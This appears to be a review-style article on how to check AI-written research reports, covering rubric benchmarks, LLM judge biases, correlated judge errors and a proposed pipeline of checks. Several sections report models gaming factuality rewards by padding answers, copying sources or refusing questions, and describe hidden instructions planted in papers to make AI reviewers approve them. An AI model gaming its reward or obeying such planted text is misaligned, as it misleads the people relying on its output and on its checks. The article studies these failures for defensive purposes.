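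Many of the items cover *implicit requirements*, which an informed reader would expect even though the request doesn't mention them. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention its side effects. Similarly, a report on whether the tutor works should mention the pupils who left the trial, even though a head teacher is unlikely to ask about them.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) started from 132 published articles by experts. A language model turned each article into a research request and a list of items, and a judge then marked the article against the list. If the article met fewer than 90% of the items on information or on analysis, the model had to start again. People then removed unclear or redundant items, and specialists spent over 400 hours refining the rest. The benchmark has 9,430 items, an average of 71 per request.

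These items contain the answer. For example, an item requires a report to give a particular reason why small cities lose workers, a mismatch in the structure of jobs, rather than just any reasons. The judge then doesn't need to know the subject, and a report with a wrong reason fails. However, people can write such items only when they have an answer they trust. Item 2 in the memo's rubric could specify 60 and 12, for instance, because those figures are in the agent's files.

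### How much current systems cover

When Li and colleagues published their benchmark in January 2026, OpenAI's deep research system, running on o3, had the highest score at 45.4%. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives newer results from September.

| Deep research system | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 51.4% | 79.8% |
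| Claude, with Opus 5 | 48.2% | 72.9% |
| ChatGPT, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemini, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.7% | 64.9% |

The gaps in all four systems' reports are mostly in the content. On DeepResearch Bench II, the reports met 81% to 87% of the rubric items on presentation but only 42% to 46% of those on information. The Meituan team ran the comparison, which includes its own system, and not every system had scores for every request.

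Systems have improved more since the first results than the headline figures indicate. The January scores came from a different judge, and OpenAI's o3 system scores 43.0% with the newer one. On ResearchRubrics, the best system in 2025 scored 67.7% with half marks and 61.5% without them. The September results don't include half marks, so 61.5% is the better comparison.

Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page lists a top score of 56.1% on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, without naming the system. For *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 44,102 items automatically from Wikipedia. The best of 16 agents reached 57.0% coverage.

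Li and colleagues drew their rubric items from their source articles, so those articles score well by design. A second expert writing on the same question might score much lower, so scores below 50% may not show the substantial gap between AI systems and human experts that Li and colleagues infer. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that recur in 3,079 Chinese financial reports and sorted them into 99 types of research. Reports on oil and gas producers, for instance, often discuss what gives a firm an advantage over its rivals and whether the advantage can last. A typical expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. Some omissions were probably reasonable, so a failed item doesn't always mean that the report needs correcting.

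### How often judges agree with people

Li and colleagues had people label ten reports, and their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the labels on 91.75% of items. Agreement was lower in ResearchRubrics, where people marked 303 reports. Measured as F1 averaged over the possible marks, it was 0.72 to 0.76 when items could only pass or fail, and 0.53 to 0.57 when half marks were allowed. Items that contain the answer may be easier to judge, but the two studies used different reports and measures.

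Deleting relevant passages from a report is a more direct test of whether a rubric can detect omissions. Wang and colleagues removed every passage that answered a chosen question from each of 30 reports, then had two judges mark the reports again. On the 27 questions they analyzed, each scored from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text barely changed. Lengthening the reports by 40% with irrelevant text had no detectable effect, although with only 30 reports the test could have missed a gain of up to about three points out of 100.

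The deletions failed to lower the score on seven of the 27 questions with one judge and on five with the other. Some of those answers may have scored badly to begin with, but a rubric won't necessarily expose every gap, even when it contains the right question.

### Who should write the rubric

Writing a rubric by hand for every memo would often take longer than writing the memo. A language model can draft one in seconds, but a model that wrote a memo without mentioning the pupils who left may also omit them from the rubric.

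There is some evidence for such shared blind spots. In ResearchRubrics, 45% to 50% of the agents' failures came from missing implicit requirements or failing to connect information. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in rubrics written by models. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Judges agreed with those choices 27 percentage points less often when they used rubrics written by models than when they used rubrics written by people. The models' rubrics covered explicit instructions well but often missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers chose hard cases, including ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary requests.

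*RubricRAG* (2026) also found that models asked to write a rubric without seeing examples captured the general intent of human rubrics but not their finer details. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their rubric items with extra qualifiers and examples, the judges' agreement with people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples written by people raised agreement slightly.

More elaborate methods reduce these problems. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separates answers by a strong model from answers by a weak one. They then look for missing items:

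1. A model writes an answer that meets every item in the rubric.
2. A reviewing model, which sees only the request and the answer, lists what a good answer would still need.
3. Another call to a model turns the relevant gaps into new items.

For the memo, the first step might produce a report that satisfies the whole rubric without mentioning departures, giving the reviewer a chance to notice that the rubric omits them. Tkachenko and colleagues also remove items that weak models meet more often than strong ones. Agreement between the resulting rubrics' rankings of answers and those of expert rubrics was 9% higher than for the next best automatic method. But if the reviewer overlooks the same things as the writer, the rubric will still omit them.

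Human-written rubrics aren't necessarily better, either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes an automated method that extracts the contents of several reports and merges them into one rubric. In a comparison, these rubrics did significantly better than human-written rubrics and rubrics a model wrote from memory.

Drawing on several sources may therefore matter as much as whether a person or a model writes the rubric items. In RubricAtlas, one expert report covered on average about half of the questions for its type, three covered 79% and ten covered 96%. Combining reports also spreads the cost, because the resulting rubric can be reused for every document of that type. For example, a school district could write one rubric for trials of teaching software, include a question about how many pupils left the trial, and pay an expert to review the rubric once.

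### Questions a reader should be able to answer

A judge working from a rubric has been told what to look for, so it may give credit for a vague hint. A question set instead tests what a reader could learn from the document. Someone writes questions with expected answers, and a model given only the document and the questions must answer each one or reply "cannot tell". A program or a second model then compares its answers with the expected ones.

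| Question | Expected answer | Answer from the memo alone |
|---|---|---|
| How many pupils started with the tutor? | 160 | 160 |
| How many of those pupils took the spring test? | 100 | 160 |
| What was the tutor group's average score before the trial? | 52 | Cannot tell |

The third answer shows that the memo left something out. The second shows a worse omission, because the memo led the reader to a false conclusion without making a false statement. A rubric would mark both items as failed, but the answers help an editor decide which omission to fix first.

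The questions have to be neutral, because one like "Why did 60 pupils leave the tutor group?" would give away the missing fact. The model may also answer from memory, particularly if the document covers a well-known subject. One precaution is to ask the model the questions without the document first and drop any it answers correctly.

For a summary, the source provides the expected answers. But a 40-page source could supply hundreds of questions, and a one-page summary should leave most of them unanswered, so someone still has to decide which ones matter. *ResearchQA* (2025) is a rubric in the form of yes-or-no questions drawn from published survey articles. The questions are about the text being judged, such as whether it addresses a certain finding or cites a certain study.

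### Testing again after every edit

Programmers rerun old tests, called *regression tests*, whenever they change a program, because fixing one part can break another. A document's rubric and question set can serve the same purpose if an editor applies them to each new draft.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) shows how necessary this is. In the study, five deep research agents wrote reports on questions from three benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics, and then revised them. Some revisions responded to a content request, which asked for something the first draft lacked, such as a missing rubric item, or to a format request, which asked for a change like adding bullet points. In the other condition, the agent was asked only to reflect on its report and revise it.

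The researchers counted an item as damaged if the first draft at least partly met it and the revision scored lower on it. The table gives the share of items at least partly met in the first draft that each agent damaged.

| Agent | Content request | Format request | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with o4-mini | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
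| Tongyi | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Averaged over the three conditions, the agents damaged 16% to 28% of what they had covered. They carried out more than 90% of the content requests, but in doing so they damaged an average of 31% of the items a report already met. At that rate, a report that met 16 items would get worse on about five while gaining the one requested.

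Inconsistent marking by the judge may explain some of the apparent damage, but not most of it. With the same judge, LangChain's agent damaged 8.5% of items when asked to reflect and 38.6% when asked for content.

Citations also got worse. After reflecting, Sonar produced reports with no citations 68% of the time. Agents also undid their own repairs over several rounds. Sonar had made 90% of the requested additions after the first revision, but its fourth draft contained only 66% of all the additions requested by then. Agents did less damage when given several requests at once than when given one.

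Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on a smaller set of questions. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan cut the damage from content requests from 29.6% to 16.1% for OpenAI's agent. Having a separate model do the revision cut the damage to 10.7%, but the share of cited claims with support fell further than it did without the remedy.

These agents date from 2025, and newer systems may revise more carefully. LongCat, for example, has one model read the whole draft and assign changes, while others each edit a single section. In the Meituan team's tests, one round of editing with an improved version slightly lowered average scores on both benchmarks, but three rounds raised them. The averages don't show how many items got worse during editing.

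A regression test should therefore compare drafts item by item. Suppose the agent adds the number of pupils who left each group to the memo, but cuts the grade and the length of the trial to save space:

```
item 2: number who left each group    fail -> pass
item 4: grade and length of trial     pass -> fail
score:  45% -> 50%
```

The item-by-item comparison shows that the agent should keep the new sentence and restore the old one. An editor who looked only at the total would accept the new draft as it is, because the score has gone up.

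## How far the checkers can be trusted

An LLM judge marked every item behind the memo's rise from 45% to 50%. If it marked even one wrongly, the memo may not have improved. Most checks that go beyond form, arithmetic and references use a language model at some stage, even if only to divide the text into claims. Those models make mistakes, writers can learn to produce text that passes, and other people can tamper with the models' input. Even a correct verdict helps only if the person who sees it acts on it sensibly.

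### Formatting, length and order

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, one answer had Markdown formatting and the other gave the same content as plain prose. The bias score is the share of these pairs in which the model picked the formatted answer, minus the share in which it picked the plain one. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model always picked the formatted answer. Soumik scored bias toward longer answers the same way.

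| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. But on 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

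In Soumik's tests, the order of the answers barely mattered, with no score above 0.04, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that models overwhelmingly prefer the first option. The findings may differ because Soumik tested order with two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Order could matter more when two answers differ but are about equally good.

These biases are most dangerous when a judge compares two drafts or gives an overall score, since an agent could then gain marks by adding bullet points. They have less chance to affect the verdict when the judge is asked whether one passage supports one claim. To compare answers, Soumik had the judge score each one against a rubric, write out its reasoning, and repeat the comparison with the order reversed. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage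 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by less for the other models.

### Models that check their own work

A judge may also be too lenient with text that it wrote itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a program can verify, such as an instruction to use no commas. They looked only at outputs that had failed a requirement and compared how often each judge wrongly passed them:

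self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes on the judge's own outputs / rate of wrong passes on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instruction-following test, 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On a coding test, GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were right. A judge can be this accurate and still have a high ratio if it rarely passes faulty code from any model. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 20.

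The cause may be a repeated mistake instead of a preference. A model that misread a problem when writing the code may misread it again when checking the code.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The effect was stronger for items that penalize a fault. The memo's rubric has one such item, which deducts points for recommending the tutor in grades outside the trial. That item's score would need rechecking if the same model wrote and judged the memo. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

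*PROVE* (2026) similarly found that every model did worst when it checked its own answers to questions about medical images. The method's AUROC was 0.726 when models checked themselves and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers. Part of that gap probably reflects GPT-5.4's general strength as a checker.

### Panels that share mistakes

Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, which of two answers was better. They then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

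effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. A unanimous vote by the ten judges therefore carried only about as much evidence as agreement among three or four independent judges.

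Stronger models were more accurate, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two judges each err on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. At a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on 4.8%, so when one judge is wrong, the other will also be wrong about 60% of the time.

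Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared errors about as strongly (0.42) as three Gemini models did (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also that accurate models tend to share their errors.

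Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because the errors of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Extra independence helps little if the added judges are often wrong. All these figures come from comparisons between answers and could differ for support checks.

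Adding a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return a probability instead of text. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so running one kind after the other gained little. Disagreement between judges is still useful to an editor. When two judges differ as widely as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did on the research agents' papers, at least one must be wrong, and a person should check the work.

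### When the test's labels are wrong

Published accuracy figures for checkers depend on people's labels for the test items. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reexamined 1,749 examples from 14 tests of whether a document supports a statement. Four language models checked every example. If a model's answer differed from the label, and three LLM judges found no fault in the model's reasoning, people looked at the example again.

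People reviewed 344 examples in this way and judged that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the models were clearly wrong in only 68. The mislabeled and ambiguous examples together make up about 16% of the whole set. In one kind of ambiguous case, a document gives 1,000.3 and the statement gives 1,000, but the context doesn't show whether the number has to be exact.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine checkers. Seo and colleagues scored the checkers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck had led o1 by 0.7 points and now trailed it by 4.2. The models ranked fourth to sixth were within half a point of one another, so MiniCheck's score was only slightly worse than the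 fourth-placed model's.

The procedure for rechecking labels may favour language models over MiniCheck. Four language models selected the labels that people rechecked, so any wrong label that matched their answers stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models probably share some of their errors.

In the same study, adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 11 of the 12 language models tested, perhaps because examples show more clearly than a general instruction how to treat borderline cases.

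### Padding a text with easy claims

FActScore and similar measures count every claim equally, so a writer can raise the score by adding trivial claims. A report with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 60%. If its writer adds ten supported statements such as "The trial took place in schools", the score rises to 16 out of 20, or 80%, though the same four unsupported claims are still in the text.

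Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *CORE*) trained two small models to write biographies, one by stating the obvious and the other by repeating easy facts in different words. They also built a filter, CORE, that removes such claims before scoring.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
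| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and knows very little, yet by the unfiltered score it easily beat ordinary biographies from a much better model.

CORE first gives each claim a weight that depends on how surprising it is:

weight = −ln P(claim, given obvious facts)

The obvious facts are statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that is 95% likely given those facts gets a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1% likely gets 4.6. CORE then selects the claims that have the highest total weight without any of them following from another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter won't stop every way of inflating a score.

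### Training on a factuality score

A model can learn to pad its answers without anyone asking it to. Developers sometimes train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers, and the model adopts whatever raises the score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore to reward a small Llama model at Meta. They tried several rewards and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained model.

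| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best factuality scores wrote the least preferred answers, because it had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding answers that a second model preferred to the original solved most of this problem and reduced precision only slightly. People did not check these results, so the evidence for both the factuality gain and the fix comes from language models' judgments.

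*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) repeated five published training methods, including Meta's. None reproduced its published results in full. On a common set of tests, the trained models were rarely significantly better than the untrained one. Meta's method received only a tenth of its original training, so this was not a full test of it. Even so, 36% of the biographies it produced contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points across the methods that gave long answers.

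Another of the five, KnowRL, seemed to improve on short factual questions because its score excluded refusals. The released model declined most of the questions, so the score covered only the few it answered.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found a different shortcut. They rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. Sentences the model wrote itself lacked support 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied, so copying was the easiest way to earn the reward. The table shows the results with no remedy and with two common remedies, keeping the trained model close to the original and penalizing copying.

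| Training | Sentences with support | Words copied | Words per answer | Requests refused | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Kept close to the original | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three trained models have better support scores than the untrained one but are less likely to give the expected answer. Penalizing one shortcut, copying, led the model to another, refusing most questions.

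Pham and colleagues propose training models by giving credit for each sentence that the model wrote instead of copying, that adds something relevant to the question, and that the passages support. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. However, two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated the trained models' answers about as good as the untrained models'.

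*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that training can tolerate errors in the reward. Both findings could be right, because a model can exploit a consistent error, such as passing every copied sentence, but not random ones. Answers drifted in that study too, growing so long on one set of professional questions that the length limit cut off 35% to 96% of them by the end of training. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra text was useful.

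### Revising for an AI reviewer

A writer can exploit a checker without any training by revising until the score goes up. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 conference papers using an AI review of each. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, although the researchers ran no new experiments.

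In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) object that the prompt in that study did not rule out real improvements. In their own study, they allowed only edits such as clarifying and simplifying, and had a model reject any others. After ten rounds, the AI reviewer's overall score was higher for 36% of 984 papers. Cosmetic editing can therefore raise scores, but not reliably. The same model wrote both the reviews and the edits, so a different reviewer might have raised its scores less often.

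*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a simulation in which AI reviewers accepted every AI-written paper within two rounds of revision but never accepted some papers written by people. The AI-written papers may have been better in some respects, but the reviewers' preference for a familiar style would produce the same pattern.

### Text written for the checker

A writer can deliberately tamper with the check by including text meant for the checker, such as an instruction to approve the document. A language model receives its own instructions and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow the writer's instruction instead. Baumann and colleagues note that scientists have hidden such instructions in papers, and that most conferences reject a paper if they find one in it.

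*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI reviewing systems on papers with inserted instructions, and the scores shifted. The system with the smallest average change still had large swings on individual papers, so a low average does not make a system safe. Another system held up fairly well, possibly because its final stage never received the inserted instruction.

Tampering can also happen outside the document. In the experiment by Zhu, Li and colleagues, a single false page was enough to distort more than half of the research reports, and a checker that searches the web can find the same page.

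One defence is to keep data separate from instructions. The checker's designer can mark the document as material to judge, restrict the model to a fixed set of verdicts, and give it no other powers. A later stage can work from the extracted claims without seeing the full text. These measures reduce the risk, but the model may still follow text it should only judge, and any false verdict passed to a later stage carries over.

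Fixed programs are a stronger defence where they apply, because a script that checks sums will flag "150 + 80 = 240" whatever the surrounding text says. A script can also compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. It can still give a wrong result if it relies on false data, such as a Google Scholar entry for a fabricated work.

To guard against false pages, the checker has to weigh its sources. It should prefer the organisation that collected the data to a page that repeats the result, and count ten pages that copy one press release as one source. If an important claim rests on a single unfamiliar page, the checker should answer "cannot tell".

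### What readers do with flags and marks

People respond to automated feedback. Baumann and colleagues describe a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI conference, in which an AI agent commented on reviewers' drafts. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% changed their reviews, though that figure doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Baumann and colleagues also describe a survey at AAAI, another AI conference, in which respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

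The specialists who audited DeepFact's agents rarely changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, but they knew that hidden tests affected their pay. An editor working to a deadline without that incentive may be less careful.

The main danger is that people stop reading whatever the checker has passed. Suppose a report has ten errors. An editor working alone finds six, and a checker flags seven. If the editor looks only at the flags, they catch at most seven errors. If the editor also reads the rest as carefully as before, they would find about two of the remaining three, bringing the total to nearly nine. An editor who could find eight alone would find fewer by looking only at the flags.

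An organisation can find out which of these happens by planting known errors in some documents and showing the checker's flags to only half of its editors. It should count both the total errors that editors find and the ones they miss in text the checker did not flag.

A checker's mark should name the property that was tested, such as "link opens" or "figure matches results file", and let the reader open the evidence. Many of the working links in Onweller and colleagues' study led to pages that did not support the claim, so a tick beside every citation whose link works would falsely reassure readers.

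### A proposed order of checks

The following order is a proposal based on this evidence and has not been tested as a whole. Before the agent writes anything, the client writes the rubric and the agent's software starts saving every source and result file. The checks then run from the cheapest and most certain to the most expensive and most disputable.

| Stage | Check | What it passes on | What goes to a person |
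|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form | A program compares the document with its template | Lists of sections, figures and references | Nothing, since the writer adds what is missing |
| 2. Figures | A program redoes the arithmetic and looks for each figure in the result files | Figures with their origins | Figures with no clear match |
| 3. References | A program searches several databases and opens every link | The saved text of each source | References that every database lacks or a record contradicts |
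| 4. Claims | A model divides the text into claims | Each claim beside its original sentence | Sentences that the model declined to split |
| 5. Support | A model other than the writer's compares claims with sources | Verdicts with quoted passages | Contradicted and unsupported claims |
| 6. Truth | An agent searches for evidence on uncited claims and those the conclusions need | Evidence for and against | Claims with contrary or inconclusive evidence |
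| 7. Conclusions and omissions | A model compares each conclusion's scope with the evidence and applies the rubric | Missing conditions and failed items | Every main conclusion |

The order of the stages depends partly on what each one requires. A support check can't start until a program has saved the source's text, and comparing scope is pointless while the figures are wrong. A full search for evidence is also expensive, so it makes sense to remove faulty references first. A cheap judge may be enough for stage 5, since Leung and colleagues cite other work in which cheaper judges matched leading models when the criteria were specific.

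Only the first two stages should be able to stop a document automatically, and the second only for arithmetic that can't be right. Errors should be rarer by the later stages, so a larger share of the flags will be false. Flags from these stages should go to an editor as questions. A program can confirm that every passage quoted in stage 5 appears in the saved source.

The writing agent should receive the flags from the early stages so that it can make repairs, but not the rubric or prompts for the last stage. Otherwise it may learn to satisfy the judge, as the trained models did. Pham and colleagues measured their results with a separate judge that was never used in training, and an organisation can keep one in reserve for the same purpose. After any repair, the organisation should rerun all the stages and compare the results item by item.

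An organisation should also test its judges on its own documents, using perhaps 100 claims that two people have labelled, with "ambiguous" allowed as a label. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose how to combine judges' votes, and they ended up with a simple majority on all eight sets of factual claims. A person should regularly check a random sample of the claims that the judges pass. Even if 30 of these contain no errors, the true error rate among passed claims could still be almost 10%.

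Every stage needs the option to abstain. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown", because a judge with no such option may invent a verdict. The summary that reaches the editor should count abstentions separately and give the reason for each. For an invented report with 40 claims, it might look like this:

```
supported       29   passage or calculation attached
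contradicted     1
not supported    4
cannot tell      4   paywall (2), site not responding (1),
                     ambiguous wording (1)
not checked      2   no citation, and no search made
total           40
```

The summary should give the support rate as 29 of 40, or 72.5%. Leaving out the last two groups would inflate it to 85%. If the editor gets past a paywall and finds the passage, the claim can move to "supported", with a note that a person checked it.
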